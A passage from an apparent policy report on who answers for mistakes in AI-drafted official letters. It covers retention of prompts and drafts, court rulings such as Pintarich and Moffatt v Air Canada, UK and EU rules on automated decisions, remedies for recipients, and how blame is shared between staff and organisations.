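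Axon has since added an option to save the original draft, but not the edited versions. The option is available only to US customers and is off by default. The system also discards anything the officer typed or dictated to guide the draft, recording only that they did so. An investigator could therefore tell that the officer had steered the report, but not in what direction.

Records also have to be searchable. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 with a keyword search, because each contained a standard disclosure. A department that discovered a wrong deadline in its briefing pack would need a similar way to find every parent who had received a letter containing that deadline.

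The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tool deletes its data once staff finalise a letter. If a victim later complained that a letter misstated why the case had ended, the CPS could compare the letter with the case file. But unless somebody had saved the first draft elsewhere, it could not tell whether the model or the author had introduced the mistake. Inspectors had a similar problem when they checked whether liaison units' changes to letters to victims had improved what prosecutors wrote. In 71 of 323 letters they could not tell, because no copy of the original draft existed.

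The CPS retention policy covers information in any medium, so the organisation could keep the first draft in the case file beside the final letter, with the same access controls and disposal date. Drafts about crimes contain sensitive details that could leak from a second store, which is a reasonable argument for deleting them. But keeping the draft in the case file would add little to the privacy risk, because most of the details are already there.

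### What the Washington State logs revealed

Chatbot logs can preserve much of this history by accident. The records requests in Washington State covered two years of officials' ChatGPT conversations in nearly a dozen cities. The logs contained both the prompts and the drafts, so reporters could compare Bellingham's "sympathetic response" about utility bills with the email the city sent and highlight the words that came from ChatGPT. Kingsland's logs allowed similar comparisons.

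The logs also contain evidence of checking that the finished documents could not provide. Sanford found that ChatGPT had given a Bellingham planner invented passenger figures for the local airport and cited a non-existent state law to an Everett police officer. When it summarised 29 public comments as worried about rapid development, an Everett employee replied that the comments seemed to support more housing. Someone accused of passing on AI text without reading it could use a record like that in their defence.

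But the record had large gaps. The requests produced no conversations from elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used both ChatGPT and Claude in her role. She said she had not logged in, so the chatbot had not saved her chats. Several employees' logs ended with "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the employees had just heard about the request. When a city has to ask employees to download their own histories, it depends on them to find and hand over everything.

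Even an incomplete record can lead to consequences. According to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*, one of Sanford's later stories prompted an investigation in Bellingham. The story was about an employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one supplier for a city contract.

Prompts can be public records under Washington law, according to JD Supra's legal commentary *Navigating the Digital Tide*. The state's definition covers any writing about government business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". In *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), a court applied it to automatic logs of internet use. The commentary argues that the case for including prompts is even stronger because someone typed them deliberately.

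Washington's retention rules let agencies discard transitory records, which have only short-term value, once they no longer need them. Lund maintains that she used ChatGPT for "transitory" work. Discarding a prompt may be fair if it only fixed the grammar in an email, but it is harder to accept if the prompt produced most of a letter to a resident, because the prompt may be the only evidence of what the official contributed. Sanford (2025) reported in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that local governments in the state were still working out their practices.

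The US National Archives has an older test for working papers that could apply to AI drafts. Under its regulations, a preliminary draft is a federal record if staff circulate it for purposes such as approval or comment, and it contains unique information that helps explain an agency's decisions or actions. An AI draft that an author sends to a reviewer could meet both conditions. If one person drafts, checks and sends a letter alone, the draft never circulates, so it would not count as a record under this test, even though nobody else has looked at the letter. An office could cover these cases by keeping the prompt and the first draft for as long as it keeps the letter.

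## Who answers to the recipient when a letter is wrong

Someone who receives a letter with a mistake in it can normally complain to the organisation that sent it, which then has to find out what went wrong. The recipient usually cannot tell whether the mistake came from a policy team, a model or the sender, and seldom needs to, but an office with good records can work it out.

One reason is that only the organisation can reopen a case, correct its files or pay compensation. The law also mostly holds the organisation responsible. In England, employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause by carelessness at work, so someone who lost money through a careless letter would normally sue the department, not the correspondence officer. Officials can be personally liable if they knowingly abuse their powers, but a hurried check falls far short of that. Nobody can sue the drafting tool,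 because software is not a legal person and has no money. How the organisation then treats the employee is a separate matter.

An organisation that is answerable for a letter does not always have to honour it, though. Courts have let public bodies disown letters and refuse to stand by wrong advice. The rulings below involve template letters, human advice, credit scores and a chatbot of unknown type. No court in these cases found that generative AI had written the disputed words, so the rulings apply to AI-drafted letters only by analogy.

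### A tax letter that nobody read

The closest parallel to a lightly steered letter is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Australia. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in income tax and $335,000 in interest. The interest had built up because he filed four years of returns late. His accountant asked the office to waive all of it.

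The request went to Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank. In his note of the call, however, Celantano recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

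On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter with a deputy commissioner's name at the bottom. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Celantano had entered some details into a computer template, one of hundreds, and the system had generated the letter and sent it from another location. He had not read the letter, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

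Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and gave him 14 days to pay $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to waive some of it, partly because it had wrongly told him that the lump sum would settle his debt. It also pointed out that statements it had sent him before he paid showed interest still accruing.

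Pintarich argued in court that the December letter was itself a decision to waive the interest, and that the office therefore had no power to decide again. He lost at trial and again on appeal, by two judges to one.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear both the tax and the interest. But they held that there is no decision unless somebody has reached a conclusion through a "mental process" and then expressed it. Nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed. Celantano had not considered whether to waive the interest, and he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000.

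The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on letters from government. They thought such cases would be rare. An agency that wanted to disown a letter would usually need evidence that it did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have judged the letter by how it looked from outside. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, he was doing his normal job, and he meant to send a letter. Nothing in it indicated to Pintarich that the office had not decided. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. He argued that if agencies could disown such letters because of what an official had privately been thinking, nobody could be sure what an agency had decided. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static",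 and he doubted that such cases would stay rare, because departments were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

Kerr's approach suits AI drafting better. Under the majority's test, the less attention a sender pays to a letter, the easier it is for the agency to argue that it made no decision. If Celantano had read the sentence about interest and left it in, the office would have found it much harder to deny that it had agreed to waive the rest.

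The majority's test could occasionally help a recipient. If an office sent a refusal that nobody had considered, the applicant could argue that the office had not yet refused, and insist on a proper decision. That would not help much if the applicant had already borrowed money or missed another deadline because of the letter.

Pintarich bore the loss. He still owed whatever interest the office had not waived, and the court ordered him to pay the office's legal costs. He had owed the interest before he received the letter, so he lost the deal he thought he had made. Kerr noted that the bank might lose out too, since it had lent money after seeing the letter.

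The ruling left two points open. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as no decision at all and make it again. The tax office chose not to argue this, so other agencies might still have been able to escape similar letters even if Kerr had been in the majority. The court also did not settle whether the office was bound by contract or by estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. The judges raised these ideas themselves at the appeal hearing but refused to let Pintarich add them, because the tax office might have presented more evidence or questioned his witnesses differently if he had argued them at the trial. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest, declined to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

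### Australian plans for reform

Australia has been considering a general law on automated decisions but had not passed one by September 2026. The government was responding to a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counts 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, with safeguards that vary from one to another. It describes a process close to Celantano's, in which a person enters data, the computer generates a decision letter, and the person reviews it and signs off. Celantano entered the data but did not review the letter.

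In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September. It would let people override automated decisions and require agencies to tell those affected that they had used automation. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

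OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) suggests one possible fix. OPC, the office that drafts the Australian government's bills, wrote it for officials who commission new laws. The note explains that a computer system needs express legal authority to make a decision under legislation, and that the law should also give ultimate responsibility to the holder of a named position, usually a minister or agency head. The law usually does this by treating the system's decision as that person's own. OPC adds that the note is not official policy.

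If the law treats a system's output as the minister's decision, it no longer matters whether anybody thought about it, but this would probably not have helped Pintarich. The tax office expected Celantano to decide about the interest and used the template only to write the letter. Most AI drafting works the same way, with an official expected to make the decision and a tool used only to draft. A law on automated decisions could easily fail to cover a letter in which the tool had also made the decision without anyone noticing.

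### When a wrong statement binds the sender

Most official letters give information and do not decide anything. A pensioner who loses money because a reply gave the wrong deadline needs a reason why the department should pay for the mistake or stand by what it wrote, but she does not need to prove that anyone made a decision.

A dispute about an airline's chatbot shows how such a claim can succeed. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and applied within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, but it would not refund the difference.

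In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of its site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the ticket price and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

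The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada sensibly rejects the idea that software could take the blame, but it is a weak precedent for official letters. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the ruling as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, whereas a department answering a letter about pensions is not selling anything.

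English courts are more cautious about claims like this against public bodies. A person who relied on careless advice usually has to show that the body took on responsibility to them for the accuracy of the advice. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1997), the Court of Appeal held the council liable after a food safety officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive building work, most of which the law did not require. A general reply about a policy would be a much weaker basis for a claim than specific instructions to one business.

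A negligence claim also only compensates people for what they lost by relying on the wrong statement. It does not make the organisation honour that statement. Pintarich already owed the tax he borrowed money to pay, so such a claim might have covered little more than the cost of borrowing sooner.

#### Legitimate expectation in England

In England, someone who wants a public body to keep its word usually relies on legitimate expectation, a doctrine that can stop the body from unfairly going back on a promise or settled practice. It serves much the same purpose as estoppel between private parties. The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as Lord Justice Bingham put it in *MFK Underwriting*, a 1989 tax case. It must also come from someone with real or apparent authority to make it. Even then, a court may let the body go back on the statement if the public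 interest is strong enough.

The leading example is *Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had persuaded Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and several other patients to move to a new facility by promising that it would be their home for life. Five years later the authority decided to close the building. The Court of Appeal held that breaking such an important promise to so few people would be an abuse of power.

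The test in these cases is how a recipient would reasonably understand the statement. A department could therefore be bound by a letter its sender had not read, unlike the department in Australia. Pintarich might still have lost in England, because the Australian majority thought his letter could be read in more than one way.

In the invented reply to the mother appealing for a school place, the promise to contact the school is fairly clear, so she could argue that it created a legitimate expectation. But a court would be unlikely to do more than make the department write to the school or explain why it would not. The wrong deadline is harder to enforce, because the academy's trust sets the date and a mistake by the department cannot change it. A legitimate expectation cannot normally require a body to act beyond its legal powers. If Parliament had fixed the deadline for the pensioner's claim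 and allowed no exceptions, a letter with a later date would not extend it.

#### Wrong advice from the US government

The US Supreme Court has been stricter still about public money. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to earn extra money driving a school bus. He asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing his pension. Staff told him a rule that Congress had since changed, and gave him an out-of-date form that repeated it. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

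In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against a man who had relied on a federal employee's wrong advice. The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them, so the employee's mistake could not entitle him to money that the statute denied him. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, also worried that the government would give the public less advice if it had to pay for its employees' mistakes. The court did not decide whether wrong advice could ever bind the government when no Treasury payment was involved. State courts have their own rules for cities such as Bellingham and Everett.

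Richmond's outdated form was much like a briefing pack that still contains last year's policy. An AI tool could send the same outdated rule to hundreds of people in a month. That would make Kennedy's concern about cost more serious, but many more people would also bear the loss from a mistake they had no way to detect.

In both countries, much depends on whether the body had the power to do what its letter promised. The Australian tax office could lawfully have waived Pintarich's interest, but the US government could not lawfully have paid Richmond. A reviewer short of time should therefore be especially careful with statements about entitlement and statutory deadlines, because if these are wrong, the recipient may have no way to hold the organisation to them.

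### Whether a nominal check counts

If a letter contains a decision, an official has usually approved the draft. The area of law determines whether a quick look at an AI draft is enough to make the decision a human one.

#### Officials acting for ministers

British constitutional law has long accepted that officials make most of the decisions that go out in ministers' names. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged a wartime government order taking over its factory. A civil servant had made the order, and the company objected that the minister had never considered it personally. Lord Greene held that because no minister could attend to everything, an official's decision counts as the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

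The *Carltona* principle has limits. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed the 1970s convictions of the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from prison. It held that the law had required the Secretary of State to consider his detention personally, but a junior minister had made the order. Councils generally cannot rely on *Carltona*, so they must delegate their powers formally.

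The *Carltona* principle works because officials answer to ministers, who can question, overrule or move them. If an official reads an AI draft, agrees with it and sends it, the principle applies as it would to any other letter. If the official approves it without thinking about the decision, it is hard to say which official's decision the minister has adopted. Parliament dealt with this for some benefits in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, much as the Australian guidance recommends.

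#### European data protection law

Data protection law addresses nominal human review more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Europe's data protection authorities concluded in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Having a reviewer who approves whatever the system produces therefore does not exempt a decision from Article 22.

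The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains.

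By analogy with credit scores, an AI draft that recommended refusing a benefit could count as the decision if officials nearly always followed it. The analogy is limited because a credit score is a judgment about a person, while many drafts only explain a policy. For example, a draft about how to appeal for a school place contains no judgment about anyone, even if the sender barely reads it.

Breaking these rules can be expensive for the organisation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal.

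#### The UK test since 2026

UK rules on automated decisions have become more permissive. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles from 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in most cases if they have safeguards in place. Stricter conditions still apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

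Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026 on what this means. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists criteria for a human reviewer. The table applies them to an invented example in which a council uses AI to assess a man's claim for help with his council tax and to draft a letter refusing it.

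| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | What this would mean for the council's letter |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision when the review can still affect it | Reads the claim and the draft before the letter goes out |
| Can influence the outcome | Can change the refusal as well as its wording |
| Has the discretion and authority to alter it | Can grant the claim, or send it back for a new assessment |
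| Has the training to understand the system and its limits | Knows, for example, that the model may misread irregular income |
| Takes the relevant data into account | Opens the man's evidence and does not rely on the draft's summary |

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision and record how they were involved. The ICO does not consider occasional spot checks enough, because some decisions would go out unchecked. If an office approved benefit refusals in batches, any that nobody had checked would count as solely automated. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. If a person only enters the data and the system makes the decision, the rules still apply.

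Celantano did little more than enter data. If a UK tax official did the same today and the system worked out what the taxpayer owed, the ICO's draft suggests that the result could be a solely automated decision with a legal effect. The taxpayer would then have rights because no human had thought about the decision, whereas in Australia Pintarich had no decision to rely on for the same reason. The comparison may not be exact, because the ICO also thinks that a system applying a simple rule that a person has set is not making its own decision, and a basic letter template might do no more than that.

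A nominal check does not make a decision invalid under the UK rules, but the organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a human look at it. An organisation that wrongly assumed its two-minute checks were meaningful would probably have arranged none of this.

The ICO's consultation on its automated decisions guidance closed on 29 May, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

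Lawyers have begun to apply these rules to generative AI. The Home Office uses one tool based on GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews and another to search and summarise its policies on asylum seekers' countries of origin. Officials still make the decisions, but Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, points out that a summary can leave out a fact that matters to a claim. The group commissioned three barristers, who concluded that aspects of this use were likely to be unlawful, according to Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*. They were advising a campaigning client, and a court might disagree. Correspondence raises a similar problem, because an official who reads only a summary of a letter cannot take into account what the summary omits.

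### What a recipient can do about a wrong letter

In England, somebody who receives a wrong official letter has several possible routes to a remedy.

| Route | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the organisation | A corrected letter, an apology and sometimes compensation | The organisation investigates itself |
| Ombudsman | An independent finding and a recommended remedy | The organisation can usually refuse to follow it |
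| Data protection complaint or claim | Copies or correction of personal data, human review of an automated decision, damages | Does not cover general advice |
| Judicial review | A court order cancelling a decision or upholding a legitimate expectation | Short time limit and high cost |
| Negligence claim | Damages | The person must prove a duty of care and a loss |

A quick correction often helps more than any other remedy. Suppose the mother reads "within 20 days" on day 22, assumes she is too late and gives up. If she complains and the department realises its mistake that week, it can tell her to check the date in her refusal letter. She may still have time, and even if she doesn't, the *School Admission Appeals Code* requires admission authorities to consider late appeals. If the department takes two months to reply, the school year may have started. An office that finds such an error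 should also write to everyone else who received the same wrong line, because most of them will not know they have a reason to complain.

If the department's answer does not satisfy her, she can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments. The 1967 law that set up the scheme requires her to complain through an MP. If the letter came from a council, she could complain directly to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Both ombudsmen normally expect a complaint within 12 months.

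Ombudsmen are well suited to dealing with mistakes in lightly steered letters. They look for maladministration, roughly poor administration that treats somebody unfairly, so they do not have to decide whether a letter was legally a decision or created an enforceable expectation. An investigator can ask what the sender checked, how many letters they had that day and who maintained the briefing pack. Under its principles, the Parliamentary Ombudsman also aims to return people to the position they would have been in without the mistake, so a person with a case like Richmond's could receive compensation even though no court would order it.

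An ombudsman's recommendations are hard to enforce. In 2024 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to women about a rise in their State Pension age, and recommended compensation. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay, although ministers later agreed to reconsider. However, in *Bradley* (2008), a case about misleading official information on workplace pensions, the Court of Appeal held that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject an ombudsman's finding of maladministration.

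Data protection rights mainly help people find out what happened and correct facts about themselves. The mother could ask for the personal data the department holds about her, which might include the prompt and the first draft if it has kept them. If the letter named the wrong school or described her daughter's health incorrectly, she could have this corrected. She could not use the same right to correct the deadline of "within 20 days", because that is a general statement about the rules, not a fact about her. If an error in her data caused her loss or distress, she could also claim compensation in court.

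Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had new duties to handle data protection complaints themselves, according to the business guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and then deal with it without undue delay. People who are still unhappy can complain to the ICO, but this may not help much. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics had accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action.

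Judicial review is the main way to challenge a decision's lawfulness in court, but a person must apply promptly and normally within three months. Making a complaint does not pause this time limit, so somebody who waits for a department to explain an AI-drafted refusal could run out of time to challenge it before the explanation arrives.

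## How duties and blame are divided between staff and the organisation

After an office corrects a wrong letter, it still has to decide how to treat the people who produced it. If the mother complains about her appeal deadline, managers could discipline the sender, question the policy team that maintained the briefing pack, or fix the tool and blame nobody. Official guidance on AI affects that choice because it sets out what staff and their employer should have done beforehand.

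### What official guidance requires

The table compares guidance from five national governments. Most of it covers AI at work in general, with letters as one use among many.

| Guidance | Duties of staff | Duties of the organisation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, *AI Playbook* (2025) | Know AI's limits and keep "meaningful human control" | Test tools, document how to escalate problems, have a review board | Free online courses |
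| Australia, federal AI policy and staff guidance | Be able to "explain, justify and take ownership" of advice and decisions | Name accountable officials and register uses of AI | Mandatory |
| Canada, guide on generative AI | "Take responsibility" for the content that tools generate | Assess risks and monitor use | Institutions should offer it |
| New Zealand, public service guidance on generative AI (2025) | Check outputs and remain accountable for decisions | Set up governance with clear accountability | Agencies should build staff skills |
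| US, memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Few direct duties | Appoint a chief AI officer, then test and monitor "high-impact" AI | Required for people who operate high-impact AI |

None of these governments sets a minimum time for checking a draft or limits how many drafts one person may check, so the duty stays the same however heavy the caseload.

The UK Government's Playbook addresses all ten of its principles to "you", which makes it hard to tell who has to do what. A correspondence officer can take a course and learn what language models get wrong, but only an organisation can meet the Playbook's requirements to test a product fully before deployment, seek legal advice and have "clearly documented review and escalation processes". If nobody had tested the department's drafting tool, a manager and a sender could each read the Playbook as making the other responsible.

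Australia separates the duties of staff from those of the organisation more clearly, although agencies are still putting the organisation's part in place. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, an AI-written summary of one department's public statements, reports that in early 2026 the department made AI training compulsory and promised that a person would check every AI output. Most of the other measures that federal policy requires were still "in development", with deadlines as late as December 2026. Staff therefore had to check AI outputs before the department had finished the controls meant to support them.

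Agencies have little chance of passing responsibility to the companies that make the tools. The Australian lawyer Pearce (2025) points out in *Use of generative AI in government* that suppliers of public chatbots usually exclude liability for what their products generate, and that agencies are "ultimately responsible" for what they publish. An agency that cannot recover anything from its supplier may be more tempted to blame its own staff.

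The US memorandum places most of its duties on agencies. But its strictest requirements cover only high-impact AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. A tool that drafts benefit refusals might qualify if officials usually followed its recommendations. A tool that explains how to appeal for a school place probably would not, so an agency could introduce it without the training the memorandum requires for high-impact systems.

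#### Ireland's ban

Irish departments are stricter about some of their most sensitive replies. In August 2026 they said that civil servants could use certain AI tools but remained "forbidden from using AI systems to generate answers" to questions from the media or from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*).

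Under this rule, a TD who objects to a sentence can expect to find an official who wrote it or chose it. The drawback is that the ban gives officials no extra time to answer a growing number of questions. TDs had asked more than 41,000 parliamentary questions in 2026 by early June, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025, according to *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026). Some officials may be tempted to use AI without telling anyone, which would leave the department with no record of which answers AI had drafted.

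### The case for holding the sender responsible

The simplest rule is that whoever sends a letter answers for every word of it. The sender is the last person who can stop a misleading draft from going out and, unlike the policy team and the developers, has the incoming letter in front of them. If officials could blame the tool for a wrong deadline, they would have less reason to look the deadline up. In the flight-simulator experiment on accountability, people who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. The rule can also give officials good grounds to insist on rewriting a letter, since they will have to answer for it.

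Holding the sender responsible also seems to solve a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had some control over it. The operator of an ordinary machine can meet this condition because the manufacturer has specified how the machine behaves. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, so Matthias argues that holding either responsible would be unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

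Language models are hard to predict, but the sender of a letter can read the draft before it goes out, so they don't need to predict it. A gap in responsibility is a more serious worry when an AI agent answers a mailbox by itself. Even then, somebody decided to let an unpredictable system write to the public unsupervised, and that person can answer for the decision.

However, reading a draft gives the sender control only over the errors they can find. Someone who has two minutes per letter and no access to the rules on school appeals can read "within 20 days" carefully and still not know it is wrong. Making them responsible does not give them that knowledge. It also makes blame depend heavily on luck. If two colleagues check their letters equally quickly but only one receives a faulty draft, only that one gets into trouble.

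### The case for holding the organisation responsible

The organisation chose the tool, approved the standard lines and decided how many letters each person would clear. In the earlier model, one-minute checks let through 33 of 40 faulty letters a month. Giving the sender more time would reduce that number, but replacing them with an equally capable colleague would hardly change it. The organisation also benefits from the time saved, and it can see patterns across hundreds of complaints that no individual sender would notice.

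Blaming the sender anyway can protect the people who made those choices. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The operators took much of the blame, although the control room's design had misled them.

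A correspondence officer could easily end up in a similar position, because the email carries their name, not the developer's. But Elish's idea applies only when the person had little control. A sender who had the appeals code open, 20 minutes to spare and permission to rewrite the letter would not be a crumple zone if they approved the wrong deadline without checking it. Investigators therefore need to find out how much time, information and authority a sender had before judging whether blaming them is unfair.

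#### Policies that rely on human review

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a related criticism of official policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. He argues that the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because a human appears to be in charge. When something goes wrong, attention turns to that human and away from the officials who bought the system. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to get public approval.

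Organisations can offer an assurance about human review in place of evidence about a tool, as happened in the UK Parliament in August 2026. House of Commons staff use an AI feature that helps them spot duplicate written questions by listing earlier ones at least 80% similar to a new one. The MP Kevin Hollinrake asked what assessment the House authorities had made of its accuracy. The answer in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) was that staff found the tool helpful and that "in any case, staff are responsible for reviewing the questions". It gave no error rate. A missed duplicate would do little harm, but the same answer would be inadequate for a tool that writes to people about their benefits.

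Green's argument is weaker for letters than for some of the systems he has in mind. Much of the evidence on human oversight comes from predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, which reviewers cannot look up as they can an appeal deadline in a letter. Green does not propose simply removing human review, which would let through every error that reviewers now catch. An office could meet his demand for evidence in advance by giving reviewers timed tests on letters with planted errors.

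#### What public-sector workers report

Surveys of staff suggest that many employers have not explained what they expect. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 people working in British education, health, social work and emergency services for *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024). About 22% used generative AI and 61% trusted its outputs, but only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on using it. Guidance has improved since then, and the respondents were not mainly correspondence staff. Still, workers who trust a tool but have no clear rules for using it are poorly placed to accept full responsibility for what it writes.

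Union evidence about AI-drafted letters is scarce. The best-documented warnings from public servants about automation concern Australia's Robodebt scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. The Community and Public Sector Union told the royal commission that its members had also raised concerns. The government did not abandon the method until late 2019.

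Robodebt's errors came from a fixed calculation, unlike a language model's, but a correspondence officer could have the same experience as Taylor. If an officer reports that the drafting tool keeps giving the wrong deadline and nobody corrects the briefing pack, the officer can fix the letters they notice, but the organisation is responsible for the wrong deadlines that colleagues miss after the warning.

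### The case for sharing responsibility

An organisation acts only through people, so saying "the department failed" can avoid naming the manager who set the caseload. It can also protect a sender who sent a letter they knew was wrong. A third position is to hold each person responsible according to what they controlled and what they knew or should have known.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson defended a version of this in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which introduced the problem of many hands that Bovens later discussed. Thompson rejects putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the failure. He also rejects blaming everyone collectively, because that treats very different contributions as the same. He asks whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether the official has a good excuse, such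 as compulsion or ignorance, though ignorance is a poor excuse if the official should have found out.

On this approach, a sender who compared the mother's letter with the briefing pack has a good excuse if the pack was wrong and they had no other source. A sender who had the appeals code and did not open it has a much weaker excuse, unless a manager had allowed only 90 seconds per letter. In that case, the manager contributed to the error without seeing the letter. Shares of blame do not have to add up to a fixed total, so criticising the manager does not excuse a sender who had plenty of time and did not use it.

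The main objection is that an office would need good records and a small investigation to divide responsibility for even one letter, and it could not do this for 33 letters a month. In the meantime, everyone involved could blame somebody else. For this kind of problem, Thompson proposes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) to make particular officials answerable in advance for designing the process and correcting its faults, so that nobody can say afterwards that it was not their job.

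Organisations could also abuse a test based on knowledge by choosing not to look for errors. A department that never audits its letters can truthfully say it did not know that 5% of them were wrong. Its ignorance should count against it, because it could easily have found out.

### A child protection report in Victoria

The fullest official account of an employee using AI on a sensitive document is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). It was published by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which regulates privacy in public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria. In about September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court, which was deciding how to protect a young child. The child's parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child.

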